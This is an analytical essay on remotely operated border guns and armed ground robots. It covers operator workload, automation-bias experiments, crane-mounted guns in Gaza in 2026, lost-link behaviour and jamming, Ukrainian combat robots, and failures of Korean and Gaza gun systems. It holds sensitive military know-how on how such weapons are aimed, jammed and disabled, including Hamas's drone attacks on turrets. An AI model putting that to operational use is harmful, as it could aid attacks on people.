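With six guns, a runner covers almost 340 metres on average before anyone looks at the alarm. A seventh gun adds a sixth to the work but more than doubles the wait. If an army plans its staffing by average load, its operators will therefore fall behind on busy nights, when wind or a herd of goats sets off many alarms at once.

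The operator can catch up most easily by spending less time on each alert. At ten seconds each, the hundred alerts from ten guns take under 17 minutes, and the log would still show that a person had checked every one.

In Gaza, this load falls mainly on the lookouts, and the gun operator has little to do until a commander decides. The commander's time is also limited. If every request took the full two minutes, he could handle 30 an hour and do nothing else.

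### How approval becomes a habit

Avital insisted that the battalion commander makes the decision, but he also called the lookout "the professional, the authority" on what is in the picture. If both statements are true, the commander decides mostly on facts that the lookout supplies. Avital said that he will "often" come to look at the screen himself, so he presumably sometimes approves a shot without seeing the person.

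A commander who has received fifty accurate reports from a lookout has good reason to believe the fifty-first, and he may ask fewer questions each time. The procedure would not change, since he would still give the order and another officer would still control the second catch. But the judgment would now be made by the lookout, a soldier of 19 or 20 who, according to one of the operators, could "only make recommendations".

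A rule about location makes this easier, because the commander has to ask only where a person is standing. "Nobody has any business approaching our border fence", a senior Israeli official said in 2007, in a remark that Defense Industry Daily reprinted. South Korea has a similar rule that anyone in the DMZ is an enemy. But farmers do have business near the Gaza fence, and Palestinians told NPR that the restrictions cut them off from valuable farmland.

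If Avital's description is accurate, the warning shots and opened domes suggest that commanders did more than approve every request. The army has not released the number of requests they refused, and even that number would be hard to interpret, because a low refusal rate could mean either careless commanders or careful lookouts. A better test would be to insert recordings of harmless people into real shifts and count how often commanders approved firing.

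### Experiments on automated advice

Researchers have run roughly this kind of test with volunteers. They call relying too heavily on a machine's advice "automation bias". People show this bias when they miss something because the machine did not flag it, or when they follow the machine even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did telling participants that the adviser was highly competent.

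Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to a gunner's in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their choice about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Because the advice was random, following it made them less accurate.

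These volunteers had made up their minds before they received the robot's input, which casts doubt on having operators decide first as a solution. An operator who sees a box already drawn around a figure doesn't even get to form her own opinion first.

In an older experiment, described in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of them. In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that pairs made these errors as often as people working alone, which is evidence against relying on a second person as a safeguard. Warning participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still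 missed as many events when the aid didn't report them.

None of the volunteers in these studies was a trained gunner. A lookout who has watched the same fields for a year knows far more about her task than a student in a simulator, and she faces real consequences if a farmer dies. But training doesn't remove the problem. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found both kinds of error among professional pilots in a simulator, and some pilots later remembered warning signs that had never appeared. An operator in a control room could likewise sincerely remember a rifle that was not in the picture. Pilots who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, which counts in favour of having a named commander, as the Gaza system does.

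The larger difficulty in applying these studies to Gaza is that, in the system Haaretz and NPR described, a person rather than software advised the commander on targets. The experiments fit South Korea's new cameras better, because the cameras' software labels a shape as human before a soldier looks at it. The experiments would also fit Gaza if the army has since added software that picks out suspicious people. They are good evidence that the bias exists and that a second person may not remove it, but the 58% and 67% figures are not estimates of how often a gunner would shoot the wrong person.

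### The crane guns of June 2026

Israeli guns now face Gaza from inside the territory as well as from the boundary fence. Under the October 2025 ceasefire, Israeli troops withdrew to the Yellow Line, which runs through Gaza, and kept control of 53% of the territory. They later expanded their control to around 70%, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza*.

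On 16 June 2026 the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026) reported that the army had placed lifting machines fitted with machine guns and cameras at 23 locations on its side of the line. Tamer Nahed, a journalist in Gaza, described them as cranes about 30 metres tall.

The height of such a gun greatly affects how much its operator can see. On flat ground, a camera on a 4.6-metre tower cannot see over a 6-metre house at any distance. From the top of a 30-metre crane a kilometre away, the same house hides only the 250 metres behind it (1,000 × 6 ÷ 24). An operator using a camera on a crane can therefore see into streets and tent camps that were hidden from the old towers.

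Mohanna and Bigot (2026), in *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans*, described residents who had changed their routines and kept off their roofs. The word "automatic" appears only in the headline, where it almost certainly refers to rapid fire. An automatic gun ordinarily means one that keeps firing while the trigger is held, as every machine gun does. Mohanna and Bigot don't report who fires the guns, or that the guns fire without a command.

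The other reports suggest that at least some of the guns are operated remotely. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights wrote that "some" of the installations were, and The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026) repeated this. Carroll (2026), in *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*, wrote that all 23 were but gave no evidence for the rest, some of which might have a soldier sitting behind them.

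Journalists also mistakenly described Sentry Tech as automatic when it was new. In 2007, JTA wrote of "automatic sensors that would shoot anything" entering the border strip, then explained that a remote operator would authorise the shot. Opall-Rome wrote of "automated kill zones" but described operators pushing a button to fire.

The casualty reports do not identify who gave the command either. UNICEF's *Geneva Palais Briefing* (2026) reported that a gun on a crane had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights named two men killed in areas exposed to the cranes. However, it called the source of the bullet unidentified in one case, and Mohanna and Bigot give a different age and wound for the same man. Nahed claimed that the cranes had killed three people, including a five-year-old girl, and that they fired "randomly and almost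 continuously".

Random fire would not show that the guns engage automatically, because an operator can also fire wildly or under very loose orders. A heavy machine-gun bullet can fly several kilometres, far past the point where anyone could recognise a person on the screen, so someone in a tent may be hit by a bullet aimed at a street in front of it. As with the West Bank turrets, residents cannot see whether anyone pressed a button.

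### The lookouts' complaints of August 2026

Two months later, lookouts complained of the opposite problem, that they could not get permission to fire. In *IDF lookouts warn of Hamas activity along Gaza’s yellow line*, Weiss (2026) relayed interviews by Israel's Channel 12 with lookouts in two sectors. One had seen an armed person who seemed to her to be planting a bomb. She alerted troops nearby, but authorisation to kill the person never came. "It gets stuck higher up", she said. Another compared the mood to the day before the October 2023 attack.

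Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu denied that policy towards threats had changed. His office added that politicians were not stopping the army from responding, and that the chief of staff had clarified the rules for opening fire.

Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *IDF troops fire on Hamas sniper near Gaza ceasefire line* that new directives took effect in early August. These may not be the change the lookouts meant. Troops could still fire at once on an imminent threat, as they did at a sniper on 11 August, but a targeted strike on anyone who was not an immediate danger now needed approval from the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, and the political leadership. In Ynet's *IDF troops say they can see Hamas operating beyond ceasefire line*, a commander in central Gaza said his troops were not allowed to fire beyond the Yellow Line at all. Either his sector had tighter orders, or he was leaving out the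 exception for imminent threats.

Netanyahu's denial is true only if "threat" means an imminent one. The lookouts were right that many decisions had moved far above the battalion commander who used to make them. Weiss does not name the weapon they wanted to use, and it may have been a drone or a tank rather than a remote gun. But the lookouts' complaint is evidence that approval in Gaza was more than a formality that August, since people high in the chain of command could withhold it and apparently did.

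Either rule could apply to the person with the suspected bomb. If a patrol is due to pass in five minutes, the danger is imminent and troops may shoot. If the bomb is meant for next week, the request has to go to Zamir and the politicians. A lookout can see somebody digging, but she cannot tell from the picture which rule applies.

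## Armed vehicles and the loss of the radio link

The safeguards in the Gaza control rooms all depend on a working connection between the soldiers and the gun, which the towers have through a fibre-optic cable. An armed ground vehicle usually relies on radio or satellite, and hills, distance or jamming can cut the signal. Somebody therefore has to decide before the vehicle sets out what it will do if it loses contact with its operator.

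### What changes when the gun moves

A surveyor can measure the position and direction of a tower once, but a vehicle has to keep estimating its own. Errors in these estimates don't necessarily affect the aim, because the camera turns with the gun and the operator aims at what is in the picture. They matter when permission to fire depends on a map. If a vehicle's estimate of its heading is wrong by 1 degree, the edge of its firing zone shifts by 14 metres at a distance of 800 metres (800 × tan 1°), which could be enough to put a farm track inside the zone.

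Driving also shakes the camera picture and the gun barrel. A tilt of a tenth of a degree moves the point of aim by 1.4 metres at 800 metres, enough to miss a person. Motors in stabilised mounts correct most of this movement, but the weight of a gun can make the vehicle itself less stable. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, the machine gun on an early US robot called SWORDS raised its centre of gravity and made it more likely to tip over on rough ground. Its successor, MAARS, is wider and sits lower.

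Detection is harder from a moving vehicle because the background keeps changing. A fixed camera can find movement by comparing each frame with the one before, but when the camera moves, the whole picture changes. The vehicle has to stop, or its software has to correct for the vehicle's own movement or recognise people by their shape. The operator also loses the advantage of knowing one stretch of fence very well.

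Battery life also limits patrols. Janes (2020) reported a claimed endurance of six hours at 5 km/h, or 30 km, for South Korea's HR-Sherpa. Round-the-clock patrols at that speed would take at least four fully charged vehicles a day, or several stops to recharge.

The radio link may limit a vehicle more than its battery does. Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous Unmanned Military Vehicles Coming Soon* describes a South Korean vehicle that can operate about 1 km from its controller, or 2 to 3 km if a drone relays the signal. Radio links can also delay the video. With a delay of half a second, someone running at 5 m/s is 2.5 metres from where the operator sees them. Software on the vehicle can track the runner and correct the aim, but if the runner raises their hands, the operator still sees it half a second late.

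### Automatic driving is not automatic firing

An armed vehicle's driving and firing can be automated separately, and descriptions such as "autonomous robot" do not specify which is automated. Vehicles that drive themselves while a person fires the gun are much better documented than human-driven vehicles whose guns fire by themselves.

The Israeli army calls its Jaguar "semi-autonomous" because of how it drives. According to the IDF's *'Jaguar'* (2021), the vehicle can travel to a set destination and steer around obstacles while observers and commanders keep full operational control. The Jerusalem Post reported that soldiers operate its machine gun remotely.

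Accounts of the war in Ukraine cause similar confusion. The New York Times' *Shorts on Troops Ukraine is Turning To Robots to Help Out* (2026) called an attack by remotely controlled vehicles an "automated attack". The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026) credits an AI system with directly engaging Russian troops, although the Ukrainian army says an operator fired the gun. The OECD entry classifies the vehicle as an AI system partly because it can navigate terrain by itself.

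Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the Jaguar, has said more about automatic fire than most makers. When it unveiled a larger armed vehicle, the REX MKII, in September 2021, IAI executive Rani Avni said that the weapon could also be made autonomous, but that this was "a decision of the user today". He added that neither the system nor the user was mature enough yet. Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders* (2021), which carried the interview, also reported the company as saying that it was not offering this capability to customers. If so, users could not choose the feature unless they could request it specially.

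Automatic driving can still affect who gets shot. The route determines which people come within range and from what angle the operator sees them. If software drives the vehicle round a corner and a stranger is ten metres away, the operator has much less time to judge than a lookout who has watched the same person approach from a kilometre away.

### Guardium, Jaguar and Athena

Israel's Guardium and Jaguar have both patrolled the Gaza boundary, but there is public evidence of armed patrols only for the Jaguar. The service record of Athena, a vehicle that carries DoDAAM's Super aEgis II turret, is much less certain. In the table, † marks a disputed point and ‡ marks a figure that comes from the maker or has no independent confirmation.

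| | Guardium | Jaguar | Athena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | All-round cameras | Cameras by day, thermal sight at night; detects a person at 1.2 km by day and 800 m at night‡ | On the standard turret, colour and thermal cameras; detects a person at 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night‡ |
| Weapon | None in 2012 | 7.62 mm or 5.56 mm machine gun | On the standard turret, 12.7 mm machine gun or 40 mm grenade launcher |
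| Driving | Operator with a steering wheel and pedals | Drives itself to a set destination‡ | Not established |
| Who fires | Nobody aboard or by remote control; operators call soldiers | Remote operator; automatic mode† | Operator or turret, if it has the standard turret's modes |
| Service | Gaza boundary from about 2008 | Gaza boundary from 2021 | Alleged use in Iraq† |
| Armed in service | No good evidence | Yes | Not established |

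*Guardium UGV Proves Reliability to Support IDF Patrols* (Rees, 2012) quotes a sergeant who recalled that the Guardium at first "broke down constantly, and often needed to be rescued". By the end of that year the army was using it around the clock. IDF (2012) states that the vehicle "is unarmed". Its operators trained for four months and then watched a screen in six-hour shifts. When they saw someone approach the fence, they ordered the person through a loudspeaker to freeze, and soldiers went to the scene. Infantry often patrolled alongside the vehicle.

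The army planned to replace the Guardium with a converted Ford truck with a weapon on top. The Jerusalem Post later reported that this successor, the Border Patroller, "can be armed" with a remotely operated gun, but that does not show that it patrolled with one. At the time, the army planned to introduce vehicles that would choose their own routes, but to keep a person involved in every decision to fire for the coming decade.

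There is better evidence that the Jaguar carried a gun on patrol. Shephard's *Jaguar prowls into action* reports that the army confirmed using the vehicle along the boundary, with a machine gun that soldiers control from a remote command post. A Palestinian armed group also published a photograph that appears to show armed Jaguars along the boundary, according to The National Interest's *Israel’s Newest High-Tech Border Guard*. The group had no reason to help the army advertise, so the photograph is useful confirmation that the vehicles were armed, though it cannot show who would fire the guns. None of these accounts describes the Jaguar shooting at anyone.

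To fire, the operator touches the target on a screen, and the mount follows it and corrects the aim. The National Interest also quotes the journalist Arie Egozie, who wrote in Shephard that "pre-programmed scenarios" let the vehicle fire autonomously where necessary. But a soldier in an army video said that a person in the control room always handles a threat. Both could be right if the software has an automatic mode that the Gaza division does not use. Egozie's claim is specific enough to take seriously, but it is a single report, and no test or incident supports it.

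IAI has since said that its technology let the army carry out "fully robotic combat missions" in Gaza. Its examples were clearing paths, bridging and dealing with improvised bombs, none of which requires a robot to shoot. Janes also mentions sightings in Gaza of old M113 troop carriers fitted with remote weapon stations and unusual antennas. Some observers thought these vehicles were uncrewed.

Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat an allegation that the South Korean army used Athena in combat in Iraq, and warn that very little public information exists. The dates make the allegation doubtful. One of their two sources is an article from 2005. South Korea's troops left Iraq at the end of 2008, and DoDAAM completed the Super aEgis II in 2010, so the troops cannot have used a vehicle with that turret there.

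An older DoDAAM turret might explain the story. The maker's description in Army Guide's *aEgis Robot* calls it the "First Deployed Intelligence Combat Robot", but does not say where it was deployed. A spokesperson for the arms company Hanwha Aerospace told Janes that its Arion-SMET would become the South Korean army's first operational ground robot. Hanwha has an interest in being first, but if the claim is true, Athena never entered regular service with that army, though it could still have been tested or exported.

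### What a vehicle can do without its operator

Lost-link behaviour is what a machine is set to do when contact with its operator fails. The basic options for an armed vehicle are to stop and shut down, drive back to a safe place, hold its fire and keep watching, or continue the mission.

| Setting | Drives without an operator | Can fire without a command | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
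| Stop | No | No | Strands the vehicle |
| Return | Yes | No | Sends it away |
| Hold fire and keep watching | No | No | Silences the gun |
| Continue the mission | If the mission includes driving | If the mission includes automatic fire | Removes the operator's control |

A remotely operated gun fires when it receives a command. If the radio link is lost, no new command can arrive, so a vehicle that stops, returns or only watches cannot start an engagement. A vehicle that continues its mission can do so only if its software can select a target and fire. If it continues towards its destination with its gun locked, only its driving has become automatic.

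Designers can mix these options. A vehicle that is set to return home but may shoot at anyone who attacks it on the way is still carrying out part of its mission. If the link fails just after the operator has approved a target, the gun might still fire at that person, who may have since surrendered, and the operator could no longer cancel the shot. A design that fires only while it keeps receiving a signal avoids this. QinetiQ's *MAARS® weaponized robot* advertises a similar design, an armed vehicle that is operational only when it receives coded instructions from its operator.

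In November 2022 the South Korean company Hanwha demonstrated its Arion-SMET ground vehicle to the US Army at Camp Humphreys, south of Seoul. According to the company's account in Military Periscope's *Hanwha Shows Off UGV For U.S. Army At Camp Humphreys* (2022), the vehicle could find its own way back after a communication failure. The South Korean vehicle with the 1 km radius also returned on its own in army trials. Returning keeps the enemy from capturing the vehicle, but it sends a heavy machine across country when nobody can brake it.

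Radio signals often drop out for a moment, and a vehicle that broke off its patrol at every interruption would be useless. A longer wait before the switch makes patrols smoother but increases the distance driven without supervision. At 10 km/h, the vehicle travels less than 6 metres in two seconds and 83 metres in thirty.

Losing the link is more serious for a gun that already fires by itself while a person supervises, because the person can no longer stop it. Unless the gun shuts down, the human goes from being on the loop to being out of it. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that, according to published details, Trophy, an Israeli active protection system against rockets and missiles, switches off on an uncrewed vehicle if communication with the remote operator fails.

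Trophy is a useful comparison because the case for automatic fire is strongest against missiles. If its designers accept an unprotected vehicle to keep the system under human supervision, a border force should find it easier to accept a gun that does not fire, because the gun's likely target is a person on foot. The comparison is limited because the vehicle has no crew to protect. On a crewed tank, people could die if Trophy switched off, but the soldiers inside can still supervise it.

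Jamming gives armies a reason to choose the riskier setting, because an enemy who learns that a vehicle stops without a signal can stop it by jamming the link. The National Interest suggests that the Jaguar's alleged automatic mode could be useful when the link is at risk, but does not report that Israel uses it that way. In *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026), Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects Ukraine to work hard on autonomy to deal with lost links and "probably crack the problem at scale".

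Noone then describes the difficulty of steering through churned-up ground, which is a driving problem. A vehicle could overcome much of the effect of jamming without automatic fire if it drove itself through the jammed area and waited for a signal before firing. It would still be unable to fire if the jamming covered the place where it had to fight.

### Ukraine's armed robots

Ukraine has tested these choices in combat more than any border force has. In its best-known case, the Droid TW 12.7, a vehicle with a heavy machine gun, reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* attributes the claim to the unit's commander, who was interviewed by the vehicle's maker, DevDroid. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, also reports 45 days and adds that the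 unit lost no soldiers.

In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), an army spokesperson said that an operator about 10 km away fired the gun once the unit had confirmed a threat. Drones overhead watched for Russian troops and sent their findings in real time. The article does not identify the link between the operator and the vehicle.

During the 45 days, the vehicle worked from several positions and left briefly every two days for maintenance and ammunition at a place more than two miles behind the front, according to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*. It carried 300 rounds, which a gun firing eight a second would use up in under 40 seconds. The commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said that the Russians never hit the vehicle or discovered that a robot was there.

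That would take unusual luck or skill. A trip out and back every two days adds up to about 44 journeys, and the vehicle would need a 98% chance of surviving each one to have an even chance of surviving them all. The New York Times reported that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy finds and destroys them. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that in some conditions four out of five fail to reach their destination.

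The sector may have been quieter than most, and LBC reports that bad weather was limiting what ordinary drones could see. The unit may also have used more than one vehicle. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, sensibly treats the story as a claim by army officials. The officials released a video, but it shows only some shots and cannot confirm six weeks of defence. No Russian account of the episode seems to be public.

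Other engagements were much shorter. In November 2025, a Ukrainian vehicle on a night trial met a Russian armoured carrier on a road. The vehicle's operators fired over a radio link until the carrier drove past and escaped, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some Ukrainian bomber drones aren’t carrying bombs anymore. They’re carrying robots* (2026). In February 2026, operators in a city far from the front used relays to send robots with rockets and explosives against a school occupied by Russian troops in Kupiansk. A Ukrainian major told The New York Times that at least nine soldiers were inside when the building collapsed.

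Satellite links have since made longer operations easier. Operators used two vehicles with heavy machine guns and three aerial drones to kill a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya, according to Noone, who credits the Starlink satellite network with making such attacks possible. The Lowy Institute says that Starlink is harder to jam than ordinary radio, but that crews still need radio backups and airborne relays.

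An attack can fail even with good radio links. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported in November that Russian drones had defeated an assault by 28 armed robots. The number of armed missions is hard to establish. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* counts more than 25,000 robot missions in August, but these include supply runs and the evacuation of wounded soldiers.

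Soldiers have also surrendered to the robots, which is a good argument for keeping an operator. During an attack in the Kharkiv region in summer 2025, one explosive robot blew up and the others were held back. Someone in the trench then held up a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender", and two Russian soldiers came out. The people watching the video could read the sign and wait, but a gun programmed to recognise raised arms would not have recognised the sign as a surrender.

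Ukrainian officials say a soldier must control everything their robots do in combat. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill because children and elderly people still live in the areas where the army fights. DevDroid has added software that helps operators detect people, but in the accounts of its use, a person still decides whether to fire.

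A guarded border differs from the front in Ukraine in ways that weaken the case for armed vehicles. Soldiers on a quiet border can usually drive to an alarm, as they did when the Guardium's operators called them, whereas in Ukraine drones may kill them on the way. A border force can also lay cables, build charging stations and maintain its roads, while a Ukrainian crew may have to steer through craters under constant jamming. Most people who approach a border fence in peacetime are not attackers. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence about batteries, breakdowns and radio links, but weak evidence of how often a border guard would need to shoot.

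### Proposals for other borders

In August 2026 the American company Foundation pitched humanoid robots to the US Department of Homeland Security for the border with Mexico. Wilkins (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, relayed a Fox News report that officials had attended at least one presentation. The headline overstates the plan's progress, since any contract remained a long way off. Foundation's founder, Sankaet Pathak, wants the robots to fill gaps between watchtowers and drones, and he has said that he builds robots for war. The report does not establish whether the border version would carry a weapon. Ukraine's army considers humanoids heavy, expensive and prone to falling over, according to Noone.

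The evidence for armed Chinese robots near India is also thin. In late 2021, Indian media cited unnamed sources who said China had sent armed ground vehicles to Tibet, including a small model called the Sharp Claw. These reports do not establish whether the vehicles patrolled the border or who would have fired their guns. Dated photographs from the border would be better evidence.

South Korea's proposal is more serious because it comes from the head of its army, Kim Kyu-ha. He proposed sending robots into the DMZ at a policy briefing in October 2026, after the September mine explosion near the Military Demarcation Line, which separates the two Koreas along the middle of the zone. According to The Korea Times, the explosion had raised the question of whether four-legged robots could do some of the searching and reconnaissance. Kim did not ask for armed robots. The army, the defence ministry,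 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the United Nations Command, which oversees the southern half of the zone, are studying how to use such machines safely.

Kim admitted that the technology has gaps, and a lost link could cause the accidental crossing he fears. A vehicle heading north at 10 km/h would cover 83 metres if it waited thirty seconds before reacting to the loss. With a position error of 10 metres, it would have to turn back nearly 100 metres short of the line to be sure of not crossing. South Korea has repeatedly accused the North of jamming satellite navigation. A vehicle that measured distance by counting wheel turns instead, with a 2% error, would be 20 metres out after one kilometre.

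None of the lost-link settings is ideal here. A robot that returns by itself may cross the demarcation line if its map position is wrong. Stopping is safer, but soldiers may then have to walk through a minefield to fetch the robot, which is the danger Kim wants to avoid. The Jaguar destroys itself if captured, but an explosion beside the line could look like an attack. The army is considering testing robots in digital replicas of the terrain before sending them in. These tests could combine a lost signal with a false position, since jamming can cause both.

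## Failures of remote guns in Korea and Gaza

A remote gun can also fail while its link to the operator is working. In May 2020 a South Korean gun failed to fire because a metal pin inside it had broken. In October 2023 Hamas attacked the guns around Gaza from the air. These are the two best-documented cases of border guns failing when soldiers needed them.

### The exchange of fire on 3 May 2020

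At 7:41 that morning, four rounds from a North Korean guard post hit the wall of a South Korean post in Cheorwon, in the central DMZ. The South Korean military gave few details at first. Ten days later, Yang reported a timeline from military officials.

| Time | Event | Minutes after the hits |
|---|---|---|
| 7:41 | Four 14.5 mm rounds hit the guard post | 0 |
| 7:45 | All soldiers at the post are ready for combat | 4 |
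| 7:51 | The deputy commander finds three bullet marks | 10 |
| 7:56 | The battalion commander, on his way to work, orders return fire | 15 |
| 8:01–8:04 | The remote K-6 does not fire, and three attempts to repair it fail | 20–23 |
| 8:13 | The regimental commander, watching by video, orders fire from a K-3 light machine gun; soldiers fire 15 rounds | 32 |
| 8:18 | The division commander orders soldiers to fire a K-6 by hand; they fire 15 rounds | 37 |

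*Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire*, a shorter report by Yang, puts the K-3 order at 8:03. The later time is more likely to be right, because the UN Command also found that the South returned fire after 32 minutes.

The firing pin is a small rod that strikes the back of the cartridge and sets it off. If it breaks, the operator can still turn the gun remotely but cannot fire it. The army bought the remote mount so that nobody would have to stand at the gun under fire, but according to Yang, the assistant gunner attempted the three repairs on the spot, which meant going back to the gun. The reports do not specify whether the K-6 that fired at 8:18 was a different gun or the same one with a new pin.

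If the pin had not broken, the South could have fired back at about 8:01, so the failure accounts for about 12 minutes of the 32-minute delay. Soldiers spent the other 20 working out what had happened, obtaining an order and preparing to carry it out.

United Nations Command (2020) investigated and concluded that both sides had violated the armistice, the North with its four rounds and the South with its two volleys. It stated that the South was responding to the North's fire, but could not determine whether the North had fired intentionally or by mistake. North Korea acknowledged a request for information but never formally answered it. In a later article for Stars and Stripes, Choi misread the findings and wrote that the inquiry could not establish which side started the exchange.

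South Korean officials thought the shots were an accident. One told Yang ten days later that the North Koreans had been changing shifts around the time of the shots, that people were farming, and that North Korean soldiers were walking around without helmets. It is unclear how much of this the battalion commander knew when he gave his order.

### Would an automatic gun have done better?

Automatic fire would have made no difference to the gun that failed, because a gun needs a firing pin in automatic mode too. It is harder to say what a working gun would have done if the army had set it to return fire by itself.

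Such a gun would first have needed to locate the source of the shots. An ordinary sentry gun detects people moving in its zone, but these shots came from a fixed post. With extra sensors that locate a shot by its flash or sound, the gun might have fired back within seconds. South Korea would then have fired on a North Korean post about ten minutes before anyone found the first bullet mark.

The usual argument for keeping a person in control is that delay gives people time to recognise an accident. The 2020 exchange supports this less well than it first appears to, because the commanders had that time and still ordered fire, answering four rounds with thirty. The second volley came 37 minutes after the hits, when the division commander chose the K-6 to match the North's heavy gun.

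Even so, an instant reply would probably have been more dangerous. The North Korean who fired might still have been at his gun, with comrades in the open beside him. By 8:13 they had had half an hour to take cover, and the South Koreans aimed their first volley at the lower part of the post. According to Choi, nobody reported any injuries.

The army could also have responded faster without automatic fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Yang that a battalion commander normally orders the use of heavy weapons such as the K-6, but that the commander of a guard post may act first. If the post's commander had used that authority at 7:51, when his deputy found the marks, the South could have responded five minutes sooner, with a person still making the decision.

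### Accidental shots toward the North

On 23 April 2025, at about 6 a.m., a soldier at a South Korean guard post in Cheorwon accidentally fired one round from a K-6 machine gun toward the North. According to The Korea Times' *South Korean soldier accidentally fires machine gun at inter-Korean border* (2025), the round went through a reinforced door, and officials presumed it had not reached the North Korean side.

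Five weeks later, at about 5 p.m. on 28 May, another K-6, at a general outpost in Yangju on the western front, fired a single round. The Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Machine Gun Discharge Toward North at Western Front GOP* reported that both accidents happened during weapons inspections. Lee's (2025) *Another Accidental Machine Gun Discharge in Frontline After a Month* reported that the Yangju round flew north and that the army had not confirmed where it landed.

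Similar accidents had happened before. The Asia Business Daily's *Dispatch of Investigation Team to UN Command GP... Investigation into Intentionality* says accidental shots are frequent during maintenance and mentions one from April 2016. In January 2023, a gun fired four rounds during an exercise, and they landed well short of North Korean territory, according to NK News. Choi identifies that gun as a KR-6, a remotely operated version of the K-6.

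| Date | Rounds | Remote or by hand | Warning to the North |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 2 | Not reported | Three announcements |
| 28 January 2023 | 4 | Remotely operated model; where the soldier was is not reported | Several broadcasts |
| 23 April 2025 | 1 | Not reported, probably by hand | Immediate broadcast |
| 28 May 2025 | 1 | Not reported, probably by hand | Immediate broadcast |

The two shots in 2025 were probably fired by hand, since a soldier inspecting a machine gun normally stands beside it. The door in the path of the April round also suggests that nobody was preparing to fire. But an inspection can include a test of the remote controls, so neither detail is conclusive.

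More frequent inspections would make soldiers more likely to find a worn pin in time, but they would also create more chances for accidents like these. Keeping the gun unloaded between inspections, as the 1st Corps began to do in 2026, reduces this risk but delays any remote shot. According to The Korea Times' *Army guards western border without loaded ammunition* (2026), the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly did not know about the change, and one of their officials said that front-line guns should normally be loaded. The corps gave no reason, but the newspaper thought the corps wanted to prevent accidental shots.

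Automatic fire would not have prevented any of these accidents. It could cause new ones, because a gun left in automatic mode during an inspection might fire at the people working in front of it.

The greater danger would come from an automatic gun on the North Korean side. South Korea's loudspeaker warnings can work because a North Korean officer can hear them and hold his fire. A gun set to return fire automatically, with a rate similar to the K-6's 600 rounds a minute, could fire hundreds of rounds before a South Korean soldier reached the microphone. If both armies used such guns, each burst could trigger another, and a mistake during an inspection could become a firefight that nobody had ordered.

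### How Hamas disabled the Gaza guns

The attack on Israel began at 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023. The Israeli army's inquiries counted 3,889 rockets, 57 drones and 114 breaches in the fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The Independent's *The ‘kamikaze’ weapons Israel’s soldiers will fear most in Gaza* reported that Hamas claimed to have used 35 single-use attack drones. The army's higher figure may include drones that dropped explosives and flew on.

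Some of the drones dropped explosives into remote-controlled gun turrets and onto the generators of communications towers. The Middle East Institute bases this partly on footage that Hamas released, which is good evidence of individual hits but would naturally leave out misses. *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, describes pictures of explosives on generators and observation posts. Snipers also shot at the cameras, and Hamas jammed communications from an army headquarters in the south. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that this type of drone costs as little as $6,500, compared with $1 billion for the border fence.

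Losing the communications towers does not by itself explain why the guns stopped working. If the guns still had their fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect, they must have failed because of direct hits, damaged cameras, lost power or damage at the other end of the cable. Neither side appears to have published how many guns failed or why.

The best evidence about a particular gun comes from the Nahal Oz base, 850 metres from the fence. According to the BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas*, the army told bereaved families that an officer in the control room had tried to shoot remotely at gunmen crossing the border. Gunmen kept shooting at the cameras, and the screens began to go dark.

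*Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024), an oral history independent of the army, names the officer as Shir Eilat and the weapon as Roeh-Yoreh, the army's name for Sentry Tech. In it, a lookout says that Eilat killed several attackers before the system stopped working completely. The two accounts agree that someone fired or tried to fire the gun, but the evidence for the deaths is that lookout's testimony. Eilat was killed that day, and only one of the lookouts on shift survived, so few people could confirm the lookout's account.

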